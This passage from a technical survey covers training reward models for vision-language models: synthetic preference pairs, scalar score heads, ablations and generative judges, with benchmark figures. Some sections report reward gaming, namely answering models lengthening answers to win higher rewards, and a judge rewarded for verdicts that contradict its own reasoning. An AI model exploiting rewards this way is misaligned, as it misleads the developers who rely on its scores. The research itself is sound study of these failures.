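The majority vote is the riskier part of the method because the most common answer can be wrong. If an image shows three mugs but the model counts four in six samples out of ten, "four" becomes the chosen answer and "three" may become the rejected one. Keeping only judgments that match the label doesn't protect against this, because a model that usually miscounts the mugs will also tend to choose "four" as the judge, whichever answer is shown first.

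### Damaging a good answer

Every method so far, except inserting errors, relies on a model to decide which answer is better. *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024) avoids that decision. In its dataset, POVID, the chosen answers are 17,000 answers from an existing training set, and GPT-4V only writes worse versions of them.

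For image descriptions, GPT-4V adds objects that often occur alongside those in the picture, or changes the relations between objects or their attributes, such as colour. One description has two men in a small boat, one rowing and the other watching a television. In the damaged version, they have fishing poles and both watch the television. For reasoning questions, GPT-4V inserts errors into the reasoning and changes the final answer if necessary. For example, it changes "Yes, there is a person standing next to some blue water" to a "no" and puts the person beside a snowy field.

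A second kind of rejected answer comes from the model being trained. Zhou and colleagues add noise to the image, keeping it recognisable to a person, and have the model predict each next word from the noisy image and the preceding words of the good answer. For a picture of a knife and a plate, the model may continue "a knife and" with "fork", because the two words often appear together. The rejected text therefore differs from the good answer mainly where the model relies on learned word associations instead of the image. In DPO training, injected errors alone reduced the share of descriptions that mention an absent object from 66.8% to 39.6%. Noisy images alone reduced it to 50.4%, and the two together reduced it to 31.8%.

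The label's quality depends on the original answer. POVID takes its chosen answers from LLaVA-Instruct, where a language model wrote them from text descriptions of the images, so some of the "correct" answers contain errors too. GPT-4V edited the original answers to produce the rejected ones, and POVID's pairs contain a text-only shortcut, a pattern in the wording that predicts the label without the image.

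### Changing one fact

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) makes the edits as small as possible and does not use a second author to write the worse answer. It starts with 70,000 human-written image captions from PixMo, a public dataset. A short program, which uses no model, changes a word for a colour, number, size or position, so "three white mugs on a wooden table" becomes "four white mugs on a wooden table". These substitutions make up about two thirds of the pairs. In the rest, the program replaces the end of a caption with the end of another, shuffles and drops sentences, or uses the caption of a different image.

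The reward model is tiny. Li and colleagues feed the image, the prompt and the caption to Qwen3-VL, an open VLM whose parameters they leave frozen. Inside the model, each layer represents each token as a list of numbers. They take these lists from one middle layer, average them over the tokens of the answer, and multiply the result by a list of learned weights $w$:

$$r(v, q, a) = w^\top \frac{1}{|a|} \sum_{t \in a} h_t$$

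Here $h_t$ is the list for token $t$, and $|a|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. This final step is called a linear head. For the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, only the 2,048 numbers in $w$ need training.

The choice of layer matters a lot. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the best layer beat the last one by 5.8 points on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench. The best layer was 4 below the top in the 2-billion model, 6 below in the 4-billion model, and 12 below in the 8- and 32-billion models. Li and colleagues chose the layer using that benchmark's labels, so the method still depends partly on human labels, although no human preferences enter the training pairs. Other settings, such as learning rate, hardly mattered, and picking the best of 540 combinations changed the benchmark score by 0.03 points.

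Training uses a variant of the Bradley-Terry loss. With eight pairs in a batch, every original caption competes with all eight damaged ones, including those that belong to other images:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{64} \sum_{i,j=1}^{8} \log\left(1 + e^{\beta (r_j^{-} - r_i^{+})}\right)$$

Here $r_i^{+}$ is the score of the $i$-th original caption, $r_j^{-}$ is the score of the $j$-th damaged caption, and $\beta = 0.1$ scales the differences. Each of the 64 terms is the Bradley-Terry loss for one comparison, because $-\log \sigma(x) = \log(1 + e^{-x})$. Comparisons across images also prevent the model from adding a different constant to each image's scores, at least in the idealised case where it can assign any score.

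### Why the edit has to be small

In the same idealised case, Li and colleagues prove that the comparisons across images have an exact best solution:

$$r^*(v, q, a) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{p_{\text{original}}(a \mid v, q)}{p_{\text{damaged}}(a \mid v, q)} + C$$

The score measures how much more likely an answer is among the originals than among the damaged captions. Any feature that differs between the two groups affects the score, even if it is unrelated to truth. If people write the originals and a model writes the rejected answers, the reward model can learn to recognise human writing.

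Li and colleagues tested this by training a head to prefer human captions to a VLM's captions of the same images. The head scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, worse than chance. When choosing among 16 captions from the VLM, it picked one that mentioned an object not in the image more often than random selection did. If a pair is instead made by changing a single word in one caption, both versions have the same author, style and length, so the head can't use those to tell them apart.

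Captions of other images are a poor source of rejected answers for a different reason. A model trained only on these was right on 99% of similar pairs but scored slightly below the untrained model on the benchmark. The model can reject a caption about a bus just by noticing that the photo shows mugs, so it gets no practice in counting them.

The original captions don't all have to be correct. In a simplified model, a share $\eta$ of the originals is correct, and each edit makes a correct caption incorrect or an incorrect one correct. The best score gap between the correct and incorrect versions is then $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$. If 90% of the originals are correct, the gap is about 2.2, so the correct version still scores clearly higher.

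Length was harder to control. The substitutions keep it the same within a pair, but shuffled and spliced captions are shorter, and the comparisons across images involve captions of all lengths. On the safety category of Multimodal RewardBench, where length largely decides the result, the 2-billion-parameter model's head scored 99.8% and the 8-billion-parameter model's head scored 18.7%. Although the training recipe was the same, longer answers tended to get lower scores from the smaller model's head and higher scores from the larger one's.

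### Results of the one-fact edits

On VL-RewardBench, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.4%, 6.6 points above GPT-4o, though the lead varies by category. On Multimodal RewardBench and its successor, the two scored about the same. The table also includes the figures Lin and colleagues report for GPT-4o and their own judge.

| Judge | General (181 pairs) | Hallucination (749) | Reasoning (317) | Mean of the three |
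|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.1% | 67.6% | 70.5% | 62.4% |
| Linear head on Qwen3-VL 32B | 47.5% | 81.0% | 66.3% | 64.9% |
| Llama-3.2-11B after four rounds | 50.3% | 51.4% | 59.6% | 53.8% |

The head does better only on hallucination, which makes up 60% of the pairs, as one would expect from training on changed colours and numbers. Qwen3-VL 32B itself, prompted to act as a judge, is a tougher comparison. It scored 64.6% on the successor to Multimodal RewardBench, while the head scored 59.9%, though the head needs less compute because it doesn't generate text.

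Li and colleagues also used the 2-billion-parameter model to compare heads trained on 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V with heads trained on 15,000 of their own. On VL-RewardBench, the heads trained on their pairs scored 67.9% to 70.9%, depending on the mix of edits, compared with 66.0% for RLAIF-V. On the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench, they led by 3 to 4 points. Their captions are more than twice as long as RLAIF-V's answers, so their heads were trained on more text for the same number of pairs. The advantage may also be specific to small heads. When Li and colleagues trained the language model as well as the head on RLAIF-V pairs, it scored 61.3% on those main categories, above the 58.4% of the best head trained on edits.

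Changing which edits a head is trained on can shift its results on particular tasks while barely changing its overall benchmark score. Li and colleagues trained two heads that differed only in their training pairs. One used the edits that most lowered the score from CLIP, an older model that measures how well a text matches an image, and the other used the edits that lowered it least. This split doesn't cleanly separate obvious edits from subtle ones, because CLIP processes only the first 77 tokens and in 43% of the pairs the edit comes later. The two heads were nearly tied on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench (60.3% and 59.7%). On VL-RewardBench, the first head scored higher on hallucination pairs (78.4% against 72.0%) but lower on reasoning (56.8% against 63.4%).

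The heads were less useful for choosing among real answers. When they selected from 16 captions of each image, they did no better than taking the VLM's single default caption, which mentioned an object that wasn't in the image in 35% to 40% of cases. A perfect selector would have reduced that share to between 6% and 9%. Yet the heads ranked an original caption above a copy with one planted error at least 93% of the time. Recognising a damaged copy is evidently easier than finding the most accurate of 16 different captions.

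On 500 hard questions about photos, the head on the 2-billion-parameter model picked a correct answer from those the 8-billion-parameter model gave 77.6% of the time, compared with 66.8% for a majority vote. But ranking the answers by the probability that an untrained model gave them reached 76.0%, and the 1.6-point gap could be due to chance.

To get a better selector, Li and colleagues trained a new head on the answering model's own mistakes. They sampled the model's answers, checked them automatically against answer keys or lists of the objects in each image, and paired correct answers with wrong ones. Trained on 3,462 such pairs, the new head cut the share of captions that mention an absent object by 5.1 points relative to the default caption, but its score on VL-RewardBench fell from 67.9% to 61.5%. The caption result somewhat overstates the improvement, because the same object lists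 were used for both the labels and the test, and a caption can avoid errors by mentioning fewer objects.

### Cost, coverage and built-in errors

These methods all cost little compared with human comparison, though their prices differ by orders of magnitude. At the reported $0.004 per instruction, rating all of VLFeedback with GPT-4V would cost about $330.

| Method | Reported cost | What the labels can cover | Error it builds in |
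|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings from GPT-4V (VLFeedback) | $0.004 per instruction | Anything the judge can rate, including helpfulness and safety | The judge's misreadings and its taste for detail |
| Claim checking (RLAIF-V) | About 90 GPU-seconds per instruction, including sampling the answers | Factual claims about the image | Mistakes shared by writer and checker, and no penalty for leaving things out |
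| Majority vote (Lin and colleagues) | No outside labels, but many samples per question | Questions with short answers | A common wrong answer becomes the chosen one |
| Injected hallucinations (POVID) | One rewrite by GPT-4V per answer | Errors that GPT-4V thinks to add | Errors in the originals, and traces of the second author |
| One-fact edits (Li and colleagues, 2026) | 10 seconds on one processor core for 22,000 pairs | Mostly colours, numbers, sizes and positions | Unlike the mistakes models really make, and no signal about helpfulness |

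Price is therefore a weak reason to choose one method over another, and the range of errors each method can label is a better one. A developer who wants a reward model to recognise a clear explanation of a chart has to use ratings, because a list of word substitutions has no entry for explaining a trend badly. For a question about how many mugs are in an image, editing the number in the answer gives a label that doesn't depend on any judge's ability to count.

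How well each dataset reduces hallucination depends on who runs the test. Zhou and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM, on several datasets and found that POVID reduced mentions of absent objects far more than VLFeedback did. For the RLAIF-V paper, Yu and colleagues tested the released POVID model using the human evaluation from RLHF-V. People found a hallucination in 67.8% of its answers, compared with 67.1% for LLaVA-1.5 without the extra training. Training on VLFeedback reduced the rate for Qwen-VL-Chat from 61.0% to 54.1%, and RLAIF-V's own data reduced it for LLaVA-1.5 to 44.5%. The 44.5% figure comes from the group that built the dataset, but the POVID result is a reason for caution about automatic tests that only look for absent objects, because a model can stop mentioning absent objects and still miscount the people in an image.

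## Training a reward model that outputs a score

A scalar reward model gives each answer one number and writes no text. To build one, a developer replaces the last layer of a VLM and trains the model on preference pairs. The choice of pairs and starting VLM affects accuracy more than most other design choices.

### From a VLM to a score

The developer starts with a VLM that can already answer questions about images, because even a large set of preference pairs is too small to teach that from scratch. The last layer of a VLM normally turns a token's list of numbers into a score for every word that could come next. The developer replaces this layer with a linear head, as in the reward model for one-fact edits:

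$$r(v, q, a) = w^\top h_{\text{last}}$$

Here $h_{\text{last}}$ is the list for the last token of the answer and $w$ contains the new weights. A language model computes each token's list from that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's list can reflect the image, the question and the whole answer. In Molmo2-4B, an open VLM with 4 billion parameters, the list has 2,560 numbers, so the new layer has 2,560 weights.

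Sun and colleagues built the reward model for LLaVA-RLHF to compute its score from the last token's list of numbers. Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*, averaged the lists of all the tokens instead. The choice made almost no difference in *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), where average accuracy was 64.8% with the last token and 64.6% with the average.

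Next, the developer decides which weights to train. Zang and colleagues froze the vision encoder and the small network that turns its output into visual tokens. Wang, Chris and colleagues (2025) froze only the encoder in *Skywork-VL Reward*, to preserve what it had learned from a much larger set of images. But if a frozen encoder's output is too coarse for counting mugs, preference labels can't add the missing detail.

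Yang and colleagues also froze the encoder and trained the language model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each weight matrix unchanged and adds to it the product of two thin, trainable matrices. For a 2,560 by 2,560 matrix, their setting trains about 328,000 numbers instead of 6.6 million. They compared different output layers and losses, but did not test freezing different parts of the model.

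During training, the model processes the image and question once with each of the two answers, and the two resulting scores go into the Bradley-Terry loss. Developers then measure pairwise accuracy on pairs they kept out of training. Most of the results below come from VL-RewardBench, Multimodal RewardBench (5,000 pairs) and MM-RLHF-RewardBench (170 pairs). The margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points for an accuracy of 90% on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, and about 2.4 points for an accuracy of 75% on VL-RewardBench.

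Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, tested two additions to this procedure. The first is a penalty that keeps the two scores of a pair centred on zero, which removes the freedom to add a constant to both:

$$\lambda\,(r_{\text{chosen}} + r_{\text{rejected}})^2$$

Accuracy generally fell as they raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.1. The second addition divides each score by $\ln(n+1)$, where $n$ is the answer's length in tokens, to counter a preference for long answers. It didn't help either, perhaps because it penalises length only when the score is positive. As an answer grows from 10 to 100 tokens, a score of 2 shrinks from 0.83 to 0.43, but a score of −2 rises from −0.83 to −0.43. They kept the plain loss, without either addition.

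### Giving the reward model facts about the image

In early experiments, Sun and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes missed hallucinations. They had built it from the same kind of VLM that wrote the answers, so it had similar weaknesses. Their remedy, factual augmentation, adds text about the image to the reward model's input, between the image and the question. For photos from COCO, a public image collection, the text is five captions written by people. For questions from A-OKVQA, a dataset that tests general knowledge, it is three annotated rationales, which are short explanations of the right answer.

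The reward model receives this text both in training and when it scores new answers. If a caption of the mug photo reads "Three white mugs on a wooden table", the reward model can reject the four-mug answer by comparing it with the caption. If all five captions mention only "some mugs", the model still has to count the mugs in the photo.

Two further rules change the reward during reinforcement learning. Of the roughly 72,000 questions that Sun and colleagues used there, 22,000 are yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions with a known answer. For these, a matching answer gets 2 extra points and a wrong one gets none, so the "correctness penalty" is really a bonus for being right. The other rule adds a term for length:

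$$c \cdot \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{896}$$

The coefficient $c$ is −10 for general questions, −40 for detailed descriptions and +2.5 for complex reasoning. A 200-token description therefore loses 8.9 points, and a 200-token reasoning answer gains 0.6. An unfinished answer loses 8 points.

The table shows the results for an answering model with 7 billion parameters. On LLaVA-Bench, GPT-4 rates the answers relative to its own. On MMHal-Bench, GPT-4 compares each answer with a human reference answer and scores it from 0 to 6. MMBench is a multiple-choice test.

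| Training | Size of reward model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 86.3 | 1.8 | 52.1 |
| Plain reward | 7 billion | 87.8 | 1.8 | 50.8 |
| Plain reward | 13 billion | 93.4 | 1.8 | 48.9 |
| Captions and rules added | 13 billion | 94.1 | 2.1 | 51.4 |

The larger reward model accounts for most of the gain on LLaVA-Bench, but only the model in the last row improves on MMHal-Bench. Sun and colleagues say the model trained with the plain reward learned to write longer answers instead of more accurate ones. Because they added the captions and the rules at the same time, the results don't show which of them helped. The length rule alone might explain much of the difference.

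On MMHal-Bench, the share of answers with a hallucination also didn't fall. It went from 67% before reinforcement learning to 68% after it, and from 55% to 57% for the 13-billion-parameter answering model. The benchmark has only 96 questions, so these differences amount to one or two answers. The average score still rose because the scale also gives points for informative answers.

Factual augmentation needs images with captions or rationales that people have already written, so it can help train an answering model on annotated images but can't help choose among answers about a photo that a user has just uploaded. Another VLM could write the captions, but the reward model would then receive that VLM's mistakes as facts.

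### Mixing labels from different sources

IXC-2.5-Reward, which Zang and colleagues built on a 7-billion-parameter VLM, works without such extra text. It relies on a broader mix of pairs, covering text, images and video. Some pairs come from existing datasets, including VLFeedback and RLAIF-V. To make new ones, the researchers took questions and answers from ordinary training data and sampled more answers from the VLM. For general questions and questions about documents and charts, they used GPT-4o to find sampled answers that were worse than the original, and used those as the rejected answers. For maths and instruction following, they chose and rejected answers using a verifier, a program that compares an answer with a known solution.

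The verifier's labels depend on correctness and GPT-4o's labels depend on its judgment, but the reward model learns a single score from both. The two answers in each pair that GPT-4o labelled also have different authors, so the reward model could learn to recognise the style of the original answers, a problem that one-fact edits avoid.

To limit the reward model's preference for length, Zang and colleagues removed pairs in which the chosen answer was much longer than the rejected one. The answering model they trained with the reward model did better on benchmarks when they left these pairs in. They kept the filter anyway, because judges such as GPT-4o give inflated scores to very long answers. This seems right, since a benchmark whose judge overrates long answers can't show whether the filter improves the answers.

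IXC-2.5-Reward scored 65.8% on VL-RewardBench, the same as GPT-4o. It scored 84.7% on the general pairs, but only 62.5% on hallucination and 62.9% on reasoning. The researchers attribute the high general score to its avoiding ties. VLMs that write a verdict often called the two answers in a general pair equal, whereas two scores with many decimal places almost never match. Part of the lead on these pairs therefore comes from the form of the output and may not reflect better judgment.

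Wang and colleagues put more work into cleaning the pairs for Skywork-VL Reward, which they built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They prepared the data in three stages:

- They combined public datasets, removed duplicates and unclear preferences, and trained a first reward model on the remaining 200,000 or so pairs.
- They scored the pairs with this model. If the chosen answer got a low score or barely beat the rejected one, GPT-4o wrote a new chosen answer. This left 150,000 pairs.
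- They added about 50,000 pairs on maths and science with answers from reasoning models, which write out long workings before the final answer. Human annotators judged whether the answers were correct and well reasoned.

A VLM wrote about half of the reasoning answers directly from the image. For the rest, a VLM described the image, and DeepSeek-R1, a text-only reasoning model, wrote the answer from that description.

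The second stage makes the preferences clearer, but it may remove useful examples. If the first reward model gave a correct answer of "Three" a low score, that pair could have helped train the final model to give short, correct answers high scores. Instead, GPT-4o replaces the answer, and the paper describes no check that the replacement is correct.

Wang and colleagues trained on image pairs first, then added text pairs at a tenth of the learning rate. The final model scored 73.1% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 48.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B when prompted to judge. Most of the gain was on hallucination, where accuracy rose from 42.0% to 80.0%. Accuracy on reasoning fell from 63.0% to 61.0% despite the new reasoning pairs. They compared the final model with other models but not with versions trained without one of the stages, so it's unclear which steps improved it.

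### Testing one choice at a time

Zhang and colleagues ran an ablation, changing one part of the training recipe at a time and keeping the rest fixed. Their default recipe trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 200,000 preference pairs.

They first varied the head. A single linear layer scored 71.2% on VL-RewardBench and 87.1% on MM-RLHF-RewardBench. Two layers with a SiLU function between them, which multiplies each number $x$ by $\sigma(x)$, scored 76.5% and 92.9%.

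The other results suggest that chance explains much of these seemingly large gains. Two linear layers with nothing between them can't compute anything that one layer can't, yet they scored 2.9 points higher than one layer on MM-RLHF-RewardBench. Accuracy on VL-RewardBench showed no clear trend with three, four and five layers, at 71.4%, 69.1% and 73.5%. When Yang and colleagues later repeated the test on another VLM, a linear layer averaged 64.0% over six benchmarks and the SiLU version 64.8%. Tanh came second in the first study and last in the second. A two-layer head adds almost no computation, so it is a reasonable default, but a linear layer is probably nearly as good.

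The choice of data had much larger effects. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of eleven datasets. The model trained on SHP's 348,000 text pairs scored 35.9% on VL-RewardBench, while the one trained on RLAIF-V's 83,000 image pairs scored 73.2%. Choosing pairs with a clear winner also greatly reduced the amount of training. For UltraFeedback, a text dataset, training on only the 63,000 pairs with the largest difference in ratings gave 56.1% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 57.1% for all 300,000 pairs.

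Text preference pairs can be as useful as image pairs for training a reward model to judge answers about images. A model trained on 378,000 text pairs from Olmo-2 scored 71.4% on Multimodal RewardBench, while one trained on two million image pairs from the MMPR dataset scored 69.8%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher score to the safety and maths content of the text pairs.

Text pairs don't teach a model to check an answer against a picture. On the hallucination pairs in VL-RewardBench, models trained on text pairs scored 57.6% to 62.6%, while models trained on image pairs from RLAIF-V and MMPR scored 92.4% and 95.5%. A developer who wants the reward model to notice when an answer miscounts the mugs therefore needs image pairs, and can add text pairs to cover safety and maths.

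The next table shows how the starting VLM and its size affect accuracy. RewardBench contains only text.

| Starting VLM | Parameters | VL-RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 1 billion | 67.0% | 77.8% | 52.7% | 68.3% |
| InternVL3 | 2 billion | 73.8% | 83.0% | 66.4% | 75.1% |
| InternVL3 | 8 billion | 74.8% | 83.7% | 67.7% | 84.0% |
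| Qwen2.5-VL | 3 billion | 71.1% | 91.8% | 66.2% | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 billion | 79.8% | 93.5% | 67.1% | 75.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 32 billion | 82.8% | 92.9% | 70.5% | 83.4% |

At 7 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-VL leads InternVL3 by 5 and 10 points on the first two image benchmarks and trails it by 8 on text. Increasing Qwen2.5-VL from 7 to 32 billion parameters adds about 3 points on two of the image benchmarks and nothing on the third. That is a small gain for more than four times the parameters, especially if the reward model has to score millions of answers during reinforcement learning.

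Combining two reward models is an alternative to using a larger one. Zhang and colleagues averaged the scores from a Qwen2.5-VL model and an InternVL3 model. If one model scores "Three" 0.8 above the four-mug answer and the other scores it 0.3 below, the average puts it 0.25 above. On VL-RewardBench, each model alone scored 79.9% and the average scored 83.4%. But on Multimodal RewardBench, the average scored 71.5%, slightly below the Qwen model's 72.6%. Weighting the models by their accuracy on 1,000 held-out pairs worked no better than a plain average.

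The final BaseReward model uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the two-layer head and was trained on 2.8 million pairs from seven datasets. It scored 82.2% on VL-RewardBench and 91.8% on MM-RLHF-RewardBench. With the same head and the default 200,000 pairs, the scores were 76.5% and 92.9%. Training on fourteen times as much data therefore improved the VL-RewardBench score but made no clear difference on MM-RLHF-RewardBench.

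### Scoring several answers in one pass

All the models so far process the image again for every answer. In April 2026, Yang and colleagues published a reward model that avoids this. They put the image, the question and all the answers into one sequence, with a special token between answers. The model processes the sequence once, and a two-layer head computes a score from the last token of each answer. The loss extends the Bradley-Terry loss from two answers to $N$:

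$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{r_{\text{best}}}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{r_i}}$$

Suppose "Three" scores 1.2, the four-mug answer 0.4 and a five-mug answer −0.5. The predicted probability that "Three" is the best answer is 0.61, and the loss is 0.49 if "Three" is labeled the best.

The time saved depends on how much of the sequence the answers share. If the image and question take up $V$ tokens and each answer takes up $a$, separate scoring processes $N(V + a)$ tokens and joint scoring processes $V + Na$. The speed-up is therefore roughly

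$$\frac{N(V + a)}{V + Na}$$

With four answers, each half as long as the image and question together, this gives a factor of 2. Yang and colleagues measured a factor of about 2.0 for four answers about an image and up to 3.9 for four about a video, where visual tokens make up nearly the whole sequence.

The training data has 436,000 examples from ten datasets, about half of them without images. Of all the examples, 35% have more than two ranked answers. VLFeedback supplies four per question, MM-RLHF three to five, and LLaVA-Critic, a dataset with labels from GPT-4o, up to 13. The loss depends only on which answer is best and ignores the order of the others. A loss that models the complete ranking averaged 63.8%, compared with 64.8% for the best-answer loss, so the order of the other answers seems to add little.

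To test whether joint scoring also improves accuracy, Yang and colleagues trained models of both kinds on the same 73,000 examples. With Molmo2-4B, joint scoring averaged 64.8% over six benchmarks, compared with 54.0% for separate scoring. With Qwen3-VL-4B, the averages were 65.1% and 63.0%, but separate scoring was better on all three benchmarks of image pairs. Joint scoring was better at picking the best of four answers about an image (58.8% against 49.6%). The speed-up is well established, but the gain in accuracy depends on the VLM and the task.

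Joint scoring also treats the answers unequally. When the model scores an answer, it can use the answers before it but not those after it, so it scores the first one without any information about the others. Yang and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers during training to discourage the model from favouring a position.

To test choices among more than two answers, they had people rank eight models' answers to 240 prompts and then sampled four answers for each prompt. On the 80 VQA prompts, their best reward model picked the answer that people had ranked highest 56.2% of the time, where chance is 25%. GPT-5, prompted to act as a judge, did so 80.0% of the time, although its own answers were among the candidates.

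### What one number leaves out

A reward model of this kind outputs a score without explaining it. In an example from Wang and colleagues, two answers to a geometry question about the area of a sector both reach the correct result, $\pi/4$, but Skywork-VL Reward scores one 5.86 and the other −15.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap means odds of about two billion to one that the first answer is preferred. The researchers attribute the low score to the repeated word "wait" and see the gap as a sign that the model gives higher scores to good reasoning. However, the answer with the high score also uses "wait" at least four times, so their explanation is a guess. A developer who took the score as a measure of correctness would mistakenly conclude that the second answer was wrong.

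The scores also don't show when both answers are wrong, because one still ranks above the other. Wang and colleagues removed pairs of equal quality from their training data because the loss can't use them.

Comparing scores across questions is risky too. Zang and colleagues found that average scores differ between task types, so a fixed cut-off would reject more answers for some types than for others. They still suggest using low scores to find bad examples in training data, and show several convincing cases, such as empty answers and questions paired with the wrong image. Sun and colleagues had tried this with their own reward model, filtering out 30%, 50% or 70% of LLaVA's training data. The score on LLaVA-Bench rose from 81.0 to at most 81.8, and the results on three other benchmarks hardly changed. They suspect their reward model was too weak, but scores that aren't comparable between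 questions may also have contributed.

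## Training a reward model that writes its judgment

A generative reward model writes its score or choice as text, often with reasons. For the mug photo, it might write that three mugs stand in a row with nothing behind them, that answer B reports a fourth, and that A is therefore better. A scalar reward model has to do all of this in a single pass through the network, whereas a generative one can work in steps, because each word it writes becomes part of its input for the next. Once it has written "three mugs", it can compare that count with the one in each answer. Developers can also train it on annotators' written reasons, which the Bradley-Terry loss ignores, and read its text to find where a judgment went wrong.

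Text output brings little benefit by itself. In the simplest version, the model reads the image, the question and both answers and outputs only "A" or "B". The loss is the negative log-probability of the labelled choice $l$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi(l \mid v, q, a_A, a_B)$$

For MSRL, Wang and colleagues trained this kind of model and a scalar one on the same pairs. When both started from an 8-billion-parameter InternVL3.5, the text version averaged 66.6% over the three categories of VL-RewardBench and the scalar version 64.3%. With 4 billion parameters, the scalar version was slightly ahead, at 61.2% to 60.5%. Any large advantage over scalar models therefore has to come from the reasons or from how the model learns to write them.

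### Imitating a stronger judge

The simplest way to teach a model to write reasons is to have it copy them. In *LLaVA-Critic*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the open VLM LLaVA-OneVision on 113,000 judgments about 46,000 images. About 73,000 of these rate a single answer, and GPT-4o wrote both the score and the reasons. The other 40,000 compare two answers. Their preferences come from VLFeedback, LLaVA-RLHF and RLHF-V, and GPT-4o only added reasons supporting whichever answer was already labelled as better.

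Training uses the ordinary next-word loss on the judgment and the reason. The correlation between the 7-billion-parameter model's scores and GPT-4o's rose from 0.36 to 0.73. On 2,000 pairs from WildVision, leaving out ties, its agreement with users' votes rose from 64.0% to 72.2%, close to GPT-4o's 73.4%. The 72-billion-parameter model started higher and improved less, from 70.8% to 73.6%. On the hallucination pairs in VL-RewardBench, which are harder, the smaller model improved from 20.1% to 38.3%, which is still worse than guessing.

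In the comparison training data, the preference comes before the reason. The model learns to write in the same order, so its explanation cannot affect its choice.

### Writing a critique, then scoring it

The reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on MM-RLHF writes first. It has two outputs. The usual language output writes a critique $c$ of one answer, and a scoring head then turns the image, question, answer and critique into a number. The critique loss trains the model to reproduce a given critique word by word:

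$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{critique}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi(c_t \mid c_{<t}, v, q, a)$$

The scoring loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with the critiques as extra input:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{score}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(v, q, a_{\text{chosen}}, c_{\text{chosen}}) - r(v, q, a_{\text{rejected}}, c_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

Training minimises the sum of the two. The critiques are based on the reasons annotators wrote for their grades. These notes are accurate but short, perhaps just "wrong number of mugs", and training on them directly helped only a little. GPT-4o therefore expanded them into fuller critiques, with instructions not to add speculation or new claims. The table shows the results on the 170 pairs of MM-RLHF-RewardBench.

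| Critiques in training | Critiques in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 75% |
| Annotators' short notes | The model's own | 79% |
| Notes expanded by GPT-4o | The model's own | 85% |
| Notes expanded by GPT-4o | Written by people | 93% |

The last two rows differ because of a mismatch between training and use. In training, the scoring head always reads the true critique, a technique called teacher forcing. This protects it from the poor critiques that the model writes early on. In use, a new answer has no true critique, so the head reads the one the model writes. Since the head has only seen accurate critiques, nothing in training has taught it to discount an inaccurate one. If the model's critique praises the four-mug answer for counting correctly, the score will probably go up.

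The 93% is an upper limit, because the people who wrote those critiques also ranked the answers, and their text can reveal the ranking. Most of the improvement came from short answers, where accuracy rose from 71% to 100%. Averaging the scores from several sampled critiques made the results worse, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to occasional inaccurate critiques.

The model also did much better on pairs from its own dataset than elsewhere. On VL-RewardBench it averaged about 51%.

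### Rewarding the right verdict

Both methods so far depend on reasons that someone else wrote, but reinforcement learning needs only the preference label. The reward model writes its own reasoning and picks an answer, and a simple rule rewards it if the pick matches the label. This check against the label replaces the separate reward model that would be used to train an answering model.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Reward*, first rewarded only a correct pick and a correctly formatted output. In training, the reasoning sometimes concluded that response 2 was better and the model then picked response 1. If the label was 1, the rule rewarded this mismatch, and the model could learn that its reasoning didn't matter. They therefore had a second VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, check whether the reasoning and the pick agree. The full reward is

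$$R = R_{\text{result}}\,(1 + 0.5\, R_{\text{consistency}}) + 0.5\, R_{\text{format}}$$

where each term on the right is 0 or 1. Multiplying the first two terms means that the model can't earn anything for being consistently wrong. For a correctly formatted judgment and a label of A, the reward works out as follows.

| Reasoning favours | Pick | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 2.0 |
| B | A | 1.5 |
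| A | B | 0.5 |
| B | B | 0.5 |

This rule also gives the wrong reward when a label is wrong. If a labeller wrongly preferred the four-mug answer, a model that correctly counts three mugs and picks the three-mug answer gets 0.5 instead of 2.0.

The training data consists of about 200,000 pairs, roughly half from MM-RLHF and the rest from VLFeedback, RLAIF-V, POVID and WildVision. GPT-4o judged each pair up to three times, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B first learned to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning. Reinforcement learning then used only the pairs whose label GPT-4o failed to match on its first attempt. This selects the hard pairs, but probably also many of the mislabelled ones.

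Training was unstable at first, partly because the model chooses between only two options and soon gets most choices right. Reinforcement learning usually rescales the rewards in a batch by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. In a batch of 256 judgments with one mistake, the mistake's rescaled reward is about −16, enough to disrupt the whole update. Zhang and colleagues discard any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. They also limit the computed change in a word's probability between the old and new versions of the model. Without these two changes and the consistency reward, the model collapsed and produced garbled text.

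One study compared four methods using the same VLM and the same 200,000 pairs. Accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 56.4% for a scalar model, 60.8% for critique-then-score, 64.8% for imitation alone and 71.9% for imitation followed by reinforcement learning. The study's tentative explanation for why imitation beat critique-then-score is that the model sees both answers together, whereas a critique covers one answer at a time.

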